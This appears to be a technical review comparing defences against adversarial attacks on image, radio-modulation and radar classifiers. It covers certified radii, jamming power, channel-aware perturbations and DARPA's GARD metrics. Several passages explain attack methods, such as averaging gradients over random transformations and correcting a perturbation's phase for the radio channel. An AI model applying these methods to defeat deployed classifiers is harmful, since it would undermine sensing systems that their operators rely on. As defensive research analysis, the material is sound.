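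Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who cannot change an answer may still be able to force the system to reject the input. A noise jammer can similarly hold a sidelobe blanker shut. A change of size ε can reduce a Lipschitz radius by at most ε, so an image is sure to pass after an attack if its radius was at least 2ε beforehand. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7 percent at a budget of 36/255. If the system rejects images with radii below 36/255, it is sure to deliver a correct answer under attack only for the 68.6 percent of images certified at 72/255.

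The check also has to be fast enough to run on every image. This favours Lipschitz networks over smoothing, which is so slow that researchers typically test it on only 1 percent of ImageNet's validation images.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who sees that an image has a certified radius of 0.4 knows that smaller changes will fail and can start searching further out. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but secrecy has limited value for a Lipschitz network because an attacker who has the model can calculate the radius from its scores. Knowing the radius also helps only an attacker whose budget exceeds it.

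The most serious objection is that attackers need not respect the budget at all, and may for example rotate the photograph slightly. Even among budgets on pixel values, a certificate in one norm may be weak in another. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion. For an image with d values, a Euclidean radius r guarantees safety against $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 1.95/255, less than a quarter of the usual 8/255. Conversely, an $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 8/255 covers Euclidean changes only up to 0.03.

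Mangal and colleagues reply that methods for small pixel changes can serve as a basis for other certificates. For example, a designer can limit the angle of rotation instead of the change to each pixel, and prove that the answer stays the same for every angle in that range. They also cite experiments in which protection against small pixel changes carried over to other changes. But such transfer is unreliable, since adversarial training against Euclidean attacks gave almost no protection against small spatial shifts. A proof about rotation covers only rotation, and the designer has to think of rotation in advance. Mangal and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can formally specify every change that leaves an image's meaning intact. If they are right, certification can rule out successful attacks within each specified set of changes, but attackers can still look for changes outside all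 of those sets.

A proof can also fail because the program that calculates it is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a team that formally checked a Lipschitz certifier and found exploitable errors in an existing implementation. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images. Some common methods approach a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping them early makes L too small and every radius too large. If the true L is 1.1 and the program uses 1, a radius reported as 0.424 should be 0.386.

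Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. Their paper does not test whether this happens. Stating the norm and the radius beside every certificate would help, though a user would still need to know what a Euclidean distance of 0.4 means for the photographs in question.

The two sides also disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose to be certified. Mangal and colleagues point to a theorem that if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, there is always a function that is accurate and robust at ε, and whose Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the boundary. The theorem does not provide a way to train that function. LipNeXt's progress on CIFAR-10 somewhat supports their optimism, but its ImageNet results show that practice is still far from the theorem.

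### Stable where the right answer has changed

A model scores better on certification when it gives the same answer throughout a region. This becomes a fault, which researchers call excessive invariance, when part of the region belongs to another class. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.42, but a change of 0.3 can turn the pictured object into something else. For at least some changes between 0.3 and 0.42, the model is provably wrong. The image still counts as a success in certified accuracy, because every answer is compared with the original label.

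This problem may already affect standard tests, since some of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs in the human study no longer clearly showed the original object. If a change of at most 8/255 turns one object into another, a certificate covering changes of that size would guarantee the original label, even though it is now wrong.

If a small patch alters the digits on a speed limit sign so that any driver would read 80 instead of 30, a certified patch defence would still return 30. Training with masks could make this result more likely, because it rewards the classifier for identifying speed limits when the digits are almost completely hidden.

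The theorem by Mangal and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that true labels do not change within the budget. They consider this a basic requirement for any robust classifier, and a designer can try to meet it by choosing a smaller ε. They also cite measurements on standard datasets in which images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. But those measurements only compare existing photographs, and an attacker can create new images. A person has to look at the altered images to judge whether the true label changes between two photographs.

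## Learned radar and radio receivers under attack

Researchers choose pixel budgets by convention, but a similar budget for a model that processes radio signals has a physical meaning, because the attacker needs power to transmit the change. Researchers have also tried adversarial training and randomized smoothing on the same radio signals, which allows some direct comparison.

Most of these experiments use modulation classifiers. Modulation is the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information, for example by switching its phase among four values (QPSK) or by combining phase and amplitude in 64 ways (64QAM). A modulation classifier identifies the modulation from the signal alone, which helps militaries and regulators monitor transmitters whose operators do not cooperate with them. The receiver records the signal as a series of samples, which are complex numbers whose two parts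 together give the wave's strength and phase. The most widely used public datasets are RML2016.10a, which has 220,000 signals of 128 samples each in 11 modulations, and RML2018.01A, which has over 2.5 million signals of 1,024 samples each in 24 modulations.

### From a certified radius to decibels

Let x be the list of received samples and δ the change that the attacker adds. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared samples, so the squared Euclidean size of δ is the received jamming energy. A certified radius r therefore covers every attack up to

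$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{r^2}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\|x\|_2} \text{ in decibels}.$$

A radius of 0.1 protects a signal of unit energy against jamming up to a J/S of −20 dB, or a hundredth of the signal's energy. If the signal has an energy of 100, the same radius protects it only up to −40 dB.

Wang and Sahay (2025), in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, call this quantity the perturbation-to-signal ratio. Their signal energy includes receiver noise, so when noise and signal are equally strong, a ratio of −20 dB is a J/S of −17 dB. Other researchers compare the perturbation with the noise, and subtracting the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels converts their figure to J/S. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε allows an energy of up to 2ε² per complex sample, so doubling ε raises this limit by 6 dB, whatever the signal's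 strength.

In the earlier radar examples, the signal from the aircraft's 100-watt jammer was as strong as the echo at 2.4 km. J/S is proportional to the square of the range, so if a learned model classified those echoes with a certified radius of −20 dB, the certificate would cover this jammer only within 240 metres. At 30 km, it would cover jammers of up to about 6 milliwatts. Ordinary noise needed a J/S of 6 dB to hide the aircraft. Between −20 and 6 dB, a 400-fold range of power, a carefully computed attack might succeed where ordinary noise would fail.

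Smoothing also needs a lot of added noise to certify a little jamming. Its radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and noise of standard deviation σ on d values has an average energy N of dσ². The jamming it can certify is therefore

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{\big[\Phi^{-1}(p)\big]^2}{d}\cdot\frac{N}{S}.$$

Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is only about 3.2 at 99.9 percent confidence. A signal of 128 complex samples has 256 real values, so the strongest jamming the certificate covers is at least 14 dB weaker than the added noise. Certifying the classifier against jamming at a J/S of −20 dB requires noise with a quarter of the signal's energy. For a signal of 1,024 samples, it requires noise with twice the signal's energy, although a longer signal also gives the classifier more samples to average.

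### What the radio channel does to an attack

An attacker who alters a digital photograph controls exactly what the model receives, but a perturbation transmitted over the air weakens with distance, reflects off objects and arrives with a different phase.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated this on RML2016.10a. The channel multiplies sample n of the perturbation by a gain of size $|h_n|$ and turns its phase by $\varphi_n$. If the attacker aligned each sample with the slope $g_n$ of the loss but ignored the channel, the loss rises by about

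$$\Delta L \approx \sum_n |g_n|\,|\delta_n|\,|h_n| \cos\varphi_n.$$

A phase error of 60 degrees halves a sample's effect, an error of 90 degrees removes it, and an error above 90 degrees makes the right answer more likely. When the phases vary randomly, most of the effects cancel. Kim and colleagues found that at low power, an attack designed without accounting for the channel had little effect.

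An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it. In most of the simulations, the best attack corrected the phase of each sample and put more power where the channel was strong. Inverting the channel is the more obvious correction, but it wastes power. Suppose the channel passes one sample at full amplitude and another at a tenth. Inversion sends the second sample at ten times the amplitude of the first, so the second sample uses 99 percent of the power and only 2 percent of the total reaches the receiver. With the best attack, 99 percent would arrive.

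Correcting the phase requires great precision. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so an error of 7.5 mm in the attacker's distance from the receiver, or 25 picoseconds in timing, shifts the phase by 90 degrees. Kim and colleagues assumed perfect timing and, for their strongest attacks, that the attacker knew the exact signal at the receiver. A real attacker that waits to receive the signal has the same delay as a follower jammer.

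Further experiments removed the attacker's advantages one at a time. The attacker did not need to know the exact signal when using a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern meant to work on any signal. With exact knowledge of the channel and 40 previously recorded signals, this attack outperformed other attacks with limited information. Knowing the channel was more useful than knowing the signal. When the attacker also had to use a substitute classifier of a different design, the attack at high power was only about as effective as one that ignored the channel.

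Position also matters, since a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. The attacker could fool both with a single transmission by designing it for both channels, but had to divide its power between them. These limits on the attacker's knowledge and position protect a receiver whatever the attack algorithm. Low sidelobes protect a radar in a similar way, but a designer has more control over sidelobes than over these limits.

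Universal perturbations are the more practical threat because the attacker needs less information. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) tests a classifier that can reject suspicious signals. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, this classifier was almost 20 percent more accurate than an undefended one, even though the attacks targeted the defended system.

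Kim and colleagues simulated the channels for the attacks they call "over-the-air". The other modulation studies described here also add perturbations in software. Some researchers have used real transmitters to attack radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. *SATversary* (2025) cites one such experiment with eight software-defined radios, and another that used radios at lower sample rates and had limited success. Results from datasets therefore probably overstate how well attacks that need precise phase and timing would work against a real receiver.

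### Adversarial training and smoothing on the same signals

Kim and colleagues defended their classifier with randomized smoothing. Training on signals with a little added noise raised accuracy at every attack strength, partly because the original training set was small for the size of the network. More noise helped against strong perturbations but reduced accuracy against weak ones.

Kim and colleagues also used noise when classifying, by running the classifier on 20 noisy copies of each signal. For one 64QAM signal that an attacker had altered to look like 16QAM, the classifier labeled 14 of the copies correctly. That was too few for 95 percent confidence, so it gave no answer. For another altered 64QAM signal, it labeled all 20 copies correctly. Kim and colleagues call this result certified, but 20 copies support only a very small radius. With σ = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, the radius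 is about 0.0011, which is a J/S of −59 dB for a signal of unit energy.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, compared smoothing with adversarial training. They trained classifiers on half of RML2016.10a and tested them on 45 percent of it. Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy than adversarial training at both training budgets they report. But certified accuracy measures how well a classifier handles Gaussian noise, which favours smoothing because the smoothed classifier had trained on that noise, while the adversarially trained one had trained on attacks.

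It is also unclear how much jamming the certificates cover. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and call it a variance, although σ is a standard deviation in their formulas. 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.1 if 0.001 is the variance, or 0.003 if it is the standard deviation. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand (30 dB) in jamming energy.

One proposed defense adds a low-pass filter, because clean signals keep most of their energy at low frequencies while common attacks spread theirs across a wider range. Training on filtered signals raised accuracy under attack by about 20 percent on average, although the filter weakened the perturbations only about half a decibel more than the signals (2.5 dB versus 1.9 dB). For single-sideband AM, it removed far more of the signal than of the attack.

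The filter does not enlarge the certified radius for a given vote. A filter with a maximum gain of 1 cannot amplify an attacker's change to the input, but it may not shrink the change either, because the attacker can put all of the change's energy at frequencies the filter lets through. The filter is therefore a threat-specific fix in front of a generic defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues write in their abstract that the filter significantly outperforms plain smoothing, but in their results section plain smoothing has consistently higher certified accuracy than the other models.

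*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy under attack of adversarial training and smoothing without certificates, also on RML2016.10a. Adversarial training did relatively well when tested on the type of attack used in training. Smoothing consistently did better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Adversarial training used an attack budget of 0.025 and the tests went up to 0.1, so the strongest test attacks had 12 dB more energy than the training attacks.

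Dong and colleagues' defence first detects an attack, then estimates how much each of the signal's 128 samples contributes to the right answer. It removes the most harmful samples from attacked signals and retrains the classifier on what remains. Compared with no defence, this raised accuracy under one multi-step attack by about 15 percent at the lowest attack strength and 51 percent at the highest. But it needs labelled examples of the attack, so it is closer to the Air Force's reprogramming cycle than to hardening.

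These two comparisons suggest that each defence does best on the test closest to its training. Neither study reports accuracy for both defences at a stated J/S under attacks adapted to each. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) uses perturbation-to-signal ratios and includes adversarial training and Gaussian smoothing among its baselines. It uses the training strength that works best across the whole range of ratios, which a designer can do only if they know that range in advance.

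### Attacks absent from training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarial training with a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the clean signal before classification. To train it, they mixed clean signals x with random noise n in varying proportions,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,n,$$

and taught the network to recover x. It never trained on an attack. In use, it treats every incoming signal as if t were 0.85, meaning slightly noisy. A lower setting removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. At 0.70, accuracy on clean signals was only 38 percent, and at 0.90 it was 80 percent.

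Liu, Wang and colleagues tested both defences on signals from RML2018.01A with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The adversarial training used PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.16. They do not state the budgets in decibels, but if the signals have an average power of 1 per sample, 0.16 allows a J/S of up to −13 dB and the 0.2 in the table allows up to −11 dB. Figures marked "at most" are calculated from the smallest relative improvement they report for each attack.

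| Test | Adversarial training | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | at most 30.8% | 37.1% |
| PGD with momentum, budget 0.2 | at most 21.9% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack, budget 0.2 | at most 26.5% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 30.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 iterations | 32.1% | 61.3% |

The denoiser did best against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which both look for small changes that are just enough to alter the classifier's answer. A denoiser can easily undo such changes if the attack was computed without it. The results suggest that this was the case, because accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. An adaptive attack would calculate its gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier, and could reduce accuracy much more.

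Training the denoiser took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training. The denoiser has no robustness certificate, but a designer could obtain one by adding random noise to copies of the input, denoising each copy and taking a vote on the classifications, since the smoothing proof works for any classifier.

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses a harder test in which both the attack and the dataset change after training. The classifiers trained on RML2016.10a and were tested on attacked signals from RML2018.01A, using only the seven modulations that both datasets contain. The attacker computed perturbations on substitute networks. Eleven network designs and five attack methods gave 55 combinations, 50 for training and five for testing.

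One of the training methods, meta-learning, repeatedly adapts a copy of the model to one combination, tests the copy on other signals with the same perturbation, and adjusts the original so that it adapts better in future. After deployment, the classifier could also adapt to the new dataset using unlabelled signals and ten labelled ones for each modulation.

| Training before deployment | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy after adaptation |
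|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning on attacks | 46.4% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training helped even on new combinations, but without adaptation the classifier was still wrong two times out of three. Random guessing among the seven modulations would give 14.3 percent accuracy. The table does not separate the harm caused by the attack from that caused by the new dataset. Training included 50 of the 55 combinations, so most or all of the attack methods and network designs in the test had probably already appeared in training in other pairings.

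Adaptation is a fast form of patching. The meta-trained classifier adapted in less than half a second with five labelled signals per modulation, while the adversarially trained one needed 15 signals and 1.7 seconds to reach about the same accuracy. In practice, the main delay would be getting labelled signals, because a cooperating transmitter has to send known signals during the attack.

### Checking a network with a classical test

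Wang and Sahay studied two tasks closer to radar: detecting a signal with an array of eight antennas and finding its direction. They simulated 30,000 signals for each task, with noise as strong as the signal. Adversarial training and a denoiser recovered some of the network's accuracy at moderate perturbation-to-signal ratios, but both defenses failed at higher ones.

The researchers compared the networks with a generalised likelihood ratio test, a statistical method that predates them. It estimates the unknown quantities under each hypothesis, such as "signal present" and "signal absent", and then compares how well the hypotheses fit. Its accuracy stayed high throughout. The test uses the covariance S(Z) of the antenna signals Z, which records how strongly the signals at each pair of antennas vary together. If ρ is the size of the perturbation divided by that of the signals, both with their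 averages removed and measured in the spectral norm, Wang and Sahay's bound gives

$$\frac{\|S(Z+\delta) - S(Z)\|_2}{\|S(Z)\|_2} \le 2\rho + \rho^2.$$

With ρ = 0.1, roughly −20 dB, the covariance can change by at most 21 percent, and with ρ = 0.01 by about 2 percent. This bound holds for any waveform, but it does not guarantee that the decision stays the same. The test also inverts a covariance matrix, which can magnify small changes, and Wang and Sahay do not calculate a radius within which the decision cannot change. The attacks they describe target the networks' losses, so their results do not show how the test would perform against an attack aimed at it.

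One proposal combines the network with a slower test. The receiver starts working with the network's quick answer while the test runs in the background. If the two results differ, the receiver uses the test's result. An attacker who fools only the network then causes a delay but cannot change the final answer.

### Target recognition in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed image, in which networks can recognise vehicles or ships. *ARMOR* (2026) uses adversarial training for this task and measures robustness by accuracy under PGD attacks. According to the paper, adversarial training often needs a larger network, which slows recognition, so the network and its hardware are designed together to try to recover the lost speed.

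A pixel budget is harder to interpret here because the image is the product of a long calculation. Image formation first produces a complex number for each pixel, and the recogniser often uses only its magnitude. For a complex image a and an added change δ,

$$\big\|\,|a+\delta| - |a|\,\big\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

A certified radius on the magnitude image therefore also covers complex changes of the same size. This does not hold if the designer takes the logarithm of the brightness, which can greatly magnify changes in dark areas. The jamming energy compared with the radius must also be measured after image formation. That step strengthens echoes relative to unrelated noise, so the noise could be much stronger at the antenna and still fall within the radius. Image formation does not weaken a repeater's copy of the radar signal in this way.

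Other attacks do not fit a Euclidean budget well. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) warp the image instead of adding a noise pattern, with separate limits for the target and the background. They report that this greatly reduces the accuracy of leading recognition networks and is harder to see than earlier attacks. They note that such networks tend to rely too much on the background. As with the spatial attack on photographs, a warp may exceed a small Euclidean budget even when a person hardly notices it. To create the same warp by radio, a jammer would have to transmit the difference between the original and warped images with the right phase, including signals that cancel the original reflections.

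No study seems to have directly compared adversarial training and randomized smoothing on SAR images or on jamming recognition. The evidence for either defence in these tasks therefore comes mainly from results on photographs and modulation classifiers.

### Recognising jamming and choosing a response

Jamming-recognition networks identify the type of jamming so that the radar can automatically choose a threat-specific fix. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes systems that identify a single type and others that list every type in a mixture. If a network mistakes deception jamming for noise jamming, the radar may apply a fix that does nothing or damages the radar's own echo.

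Attacking this network may be easier than attacking a modulation classifier, because a jammer can add the perturbation to its own jamming before transmitting it. Both then travel the same path, so the perturbation keeps its phase and timing relative to the jamming, and the attacker avoids much of the difficulty that Kim and colleagues found. The echo and noise at the radar still vary, however. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) also reports that existing attacks become much less successful when the attacker designs them on a convolutional network and the radar uses a transformer.

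After recognising the jamming, the radar can use a learned policy to choose its next waveform. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) combines the two steps. *Radar Anti-jamming Strategy Learning via Domain-knowledge Enhanced Online Convex Optimization* (2024) criticises earlier online methods for needing too much experience or failing to model how the jammer behaves. It is hard to find measurements of how much performance a trained policy loses against an unfamiliar jammer.

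The earlier frequency-agility example shows how large the loss could be. The radar sends four subpulses, each on any of three channels. If the jammer in training always blocks one of the two lower channels for each subpulse, the radar learns to use only the third. A new jammer that always blocks the third channel would then block all four subpulses.

| Illustration only: subpulses out of four that avoid jamming | Jammer from training | New jammer |
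|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 4.0 | 0 |
| Random choice of channel | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Random for half of the subpulses, learned for the rest | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The learned policy fails completely against the new jammer, while random choice works equally well against both the new jammer and the familiar one. Mixing the learned policy with random choice gives up some performance against the familiar jammer for some protection against the new one. A policy that keeps learning can recover, but it may take too long, as some methods did in the simulations by Liu, Pu and colleagues.

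## What each defence assumes about the attacker

In the last example, choosing channels at random protected the radar equally well against both jammers because neither could predict the next channel. Other defences make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, when the attacker must act and what limits the attack.

| Defence | What the attacker must not know | When the attacker must act | What limits the attack |
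|---|---|---|---|
| Random frequency hopping | The next frequency | After the pulse arrives, often within microseconds | Power and reaction time |
| Sidelobe cancellation | Nothing | Any time | The number of directions to jam from |
| Filter for interrupted-sampling jamming | That the radar uses it | While the pulse is arriving | The gaps in the jamming |
| Random changes to the input, without a certificate | The changes drawn for this input | Any time before the input arrives | The perturbation budget |
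| Adversarial training | Nothing | Any time before the input arrives | The perturbation budget |
| Lipschitz certificate | Nothing | Any time before the input arrives | The perturbation budget |
| Randomized smoothing | The noise drawn for this input | Any time before the input arrives | The perturbation budget |

A Lipschitz certificate holds even if the attacker has a copy of the model and plenty of time to study it. Randomized smoothing offers nearly the same protection, but the attacker must not know the program's random numbers in advance. An attacker who did could look for a change that misleads that particular sample of noisy copies, and the proof would not cover it.

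### Averaging over a model's randomness

Around 2018 several researchers tried to protect classifiers by making them random, without proving anything about the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper assumed that the attacker knew the model, the defence and the probabilities of each random choice, but not its outcome. A jammer that knows a radar's list of channels, but not which one it will use next, is in the same position.

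One of the defences resized each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations, and the model still correctly classified 32.8 percent of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible.

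Athalye and colleagues did not need to try every combination. If t is a random transformation, the slope of the average loss equals the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big].$$

The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations at each step, average the resulting gradients, and move the image in that direction. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, this attack reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. The model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

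Another defence randomly switched off some of the network's internal values. An attack that averaged ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's accuracy to zero at the same budget. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took one step, calculated from one draw.

Averaging works here, but not against frequency hopping, because of how much the random choices have in common. Suppose there are L equally likely choices, the slope of the loss has length G under each, and the cosine of the angle between any two slopes is ρ. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the average slope, the loss under every choice rises by about

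$$\varepsilon G \sqrt{\frac{1 + (L-1)\rho}{L}}.$$

An attacker who knew the choice in advance could raise it by εG. If the slopes are unrelated, ρ is zero, and with 100 choices the attack has a tenth of its full effect. The attacker then needs 100 times the energy to make up for not knowing the choice, the same 20 dB that a noise jammer loses against a radar with 100 channels. But if ρ is 0.25, the attack keeps half its effect however many choices there are, and four times the energy is enough. Jamming one radar channel has no effect on another, but the network processes a picture enlarged by a few pixels in much the same way as the original. The 12,528 combinations therefore gave far less protection than the same number of unrelated choices would have.

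Seven of the nine defences relied on making slopes hard to calculate, some of them through randomness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not lower the robustness claimed for the other two, which both used adversarial training. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a randomised defence must now show that its success does not come from making slopes hard to calculate. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because its proof, which concerns the average over all the noise, already covers the worst perturbation.

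Athalye and colleagues also argue that limiting the attacker's computing power is not meaningful. They do not consider a model more robust for taking ten seconds to attack instead of one. In its call for proposals *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), however, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, criticises existing attacks for assuming unlimited resources.

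Which view is right depends on when the attacker has to do the computing. An attacker who designs a sticker for a road sign can let a computer run for weeks. One who tailors a perturbation to a live radio signal has much less time, because 128 samples at a million samples a second last 128 microseconds. A universal perturbation avoids that deadline because the attacker can compute it beforehand. But an attacker cannot learn a radar's frequency in advance if the radar has not yet chosen it.

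### What a shared secret is worth

Information theory gives an exact value for secrecy in a simple case, the Gaussian arbitrarily varying channel. A sender transmits a list of numbers $x_i$, a jammer adds numbers $s_i$, and the receiver gets

$$y_i = x_i + s_i + w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is random noise of power σ². The sender's average power is at most P and the jammer's at most Λ. The jammer may send anything within that limit. The channel's capacity is the highest rate, in bits per number sent, at which the receiver can recover messages with as few errors as the designer likes.

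Suppose first that the sender and receiver share a secret that selects the code for each message. Hughes and Narayan proved in 1987 that the capacity is then

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{\Lambda + \sigma^2}\right).$$

If the sender and receiver share a secret, the jammer can do no more harm than ordinary noise of the same power. Csiszár and Narayan showed in 1991 that without a secret, the capacity is the same if the sender's power P exceeds the jammer's power Λ, and zero otherwise. *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* (2012) sets out both results. With P = 3, Λ = 4 and background noise σ² = 1, the capacity is 0.34 bits with a secret and zero without one. If the sender raises P to just above 4, the capacity without a secret jumps from zero to 0.42 bits.

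The capacity falls to zero because the jammer can imitate the sender. Whenever Λ is at least P, the jammer has enough power to choose a random message and transmit it in the public code. The receiver then gets the sum of two valid signals and some noise, which looks the same whether the sender sent message A and the jammer sent B, or the reverse. Any rule that picks A in one case is wrong in the other, so with many possible messages the receiver is wrong at least about half the time.

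If the code is secret, the jammer's message almost certainly isn't valid, so the receiver can treat it as noise. In radar terms, secrecy turns deception jamming into noise jamming. *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* proves that the secret's length needs to grow only as the logarithm of the message's length. For a message of a million numbers, the secret needs 20 bits times a constant.

A radar can use this kind of secret with almost no extra effort, because it is both sender and receiver and can store what it transmitted. But the theorem assumes that the jammer cannot learn the code before it acts, so the secret protects the radar only until a repeater receives the pulse.

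An image classifier usually has no such secret, because it does not control how the photograph is taken. It can make random choices only after the image arrives. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (2018) distinguishes this private randomness from a secret that sender and receiver share. Private randomness does not restore the lost capacity in the Gaussian channel, because when the sender chooses its signals at random, the jammer can imitate it by doing the same. A sensor that emits its own signal, such as lidar, could use a shared secret as a radar does.

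### Limits that cost the attacker something

The limit Λ on jamming power has a physical meaning. More power requires a larger transmitter and more energy, adds weight to the aircraft, and makes the jammer easier to find. Because power is limited, a designer can work out how a jammer should allocate it.

*The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) describes Hughes and Narayan's solution for several bands with different amounts of natural noise. The jammer fills the quietest bands first, and the sender then does the same with its own power. Suppose two bands have noise of 1 and 3 and the jammer has a power of 4. It does best by putting 3 in the quiet band and 1 in the noisy one, which brings the total noise in each to 4. A sender with a power of 8 then splits it evenly and gets a total of one bit each time it uses the two bands. If the jammer put all its power in the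 quiet band, the sender would get 1.05 bits. The sender is guaranteed a minimum rate that the jammer cannot lower without more power.

Certified accuracy also gives a guaranteed minimum, but only against attackers who keep their changes within the limit the researcher set. Cullen and colleagues note that the size of a certified region can indicate the resources an attack requires and how easily people would detect it. For many attacks on images, neither connection is strong. Bright ink costs about the same as faint ink, and changing a digital file by 80/255 takes no more effort than changing it by 8/255. A larger change is easier to see, but this matters only if a person looks at the image and knows what it should look like.

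Some researchers have chosen budgets that fit physical attacks better. In the seventh evaluation of DARPA's GARD programme, the attacker could fill a patch with any colours, because patches cover only a small part of the scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) uses a similar test, with 20 simulated street scenes that each contain a green rectangle for the attacker to repaint. It draws the patch inside the simulated scene, whereas GARD pasted its patch onto the finished image.

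A limit on area is more realistic than a limit on brightness, because an attacker needs somewhere to put a poster and a large one attracts attention. But a certificate for small changes provides almost no guarantee against a patch of this kind. In a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a patch of 100 by 100 covers 1 percent of the area. Repainting it can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 173, while the largest radius in the ImageNet results described earlier was 1.

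### What the attacker risks

Home-on-jam makes strong jamming dangerous for the jammer, but attacking an image classifier carries no comparable risk in itself. A failed attempt reveals little, and the attacker can usually try again.

A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability q, and otherwise has no consequences. The expected number of successes before the attacker is caught is

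$$\frac{p}{q}.$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 model fails on 26.3 percent of attacked images. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent per attempt, the attacker can expect about 26 successes before being caught. Halving the model's failure rate reduces this to 13, while raising the chance of being caught to 10 percent reduces it to 2.6. Where detection is very rare, improving it may therefore take less effort than making the model more robust.

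The operator of an online model may catch an attacker who sends hundreds of nearly identical queries, and can then close the account. However, an attacker who works on a substitute model sends only the finished image. According to DARPA's call for proposals, these "blind" attacks also defeat any defence that only hides the model. Detecting the finished image is difficult too. One statistical detector that Athalye and colleagues examined missed the adversarial examples that the classifier accepted with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know the detector existed.

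Attacks on radio receivers are different, because the attacker has to transmit and a direction finder can locate the source. Home-on-jam would work against such an attacker in principle, but a well-designed perturbation needs little power. In the earlier example, it might succeed with 1/400 of the power ordinary noise needs, so a missile would have to be 20 times closer to receive an equally strong signal.

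### GARD and the search for broad defences

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals for GARD, a four-year programme, excluded research "solely focused on developing defenses to specific attacks". It described existing defences as mostly reactive and tied to particular attacks, but made a partial exception for adversarial training, because that works against any attack algorithm that stays within the perturbation budget used in training.

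GARD scored each defence with two ratios. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of an undefended model that nobody attacks, $a_1$ its accuracy under attack, $a_2$ the accuracy of a standard defence under attack, and $a_3$ that of the new defence. The ratios are

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{a_3 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}, \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{a_3 - a_1}{a_2 - a_1}.$$

DFOM is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence restores, and DIBD compares it with the standard defence. For images, the goals were a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3 in the first phase, rising to 0.95 and 3 in the last. For sound and video, the final DIBD goal was 100.

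These goals were ambitious, judging by the CIFAR-10 figures given earlier. If the 2018 adversarial training method, at 44.0 percent, is the standard defence, the current record of 73.7 percent has a DFOM of 0.74 and a DIBD of 1.7, well short of the final goals. A DIBD of 3 is impossible on this test, because even a perfect defence would score only 2.3. The comparison is rough, because GARD used its own scenarios with larger images.

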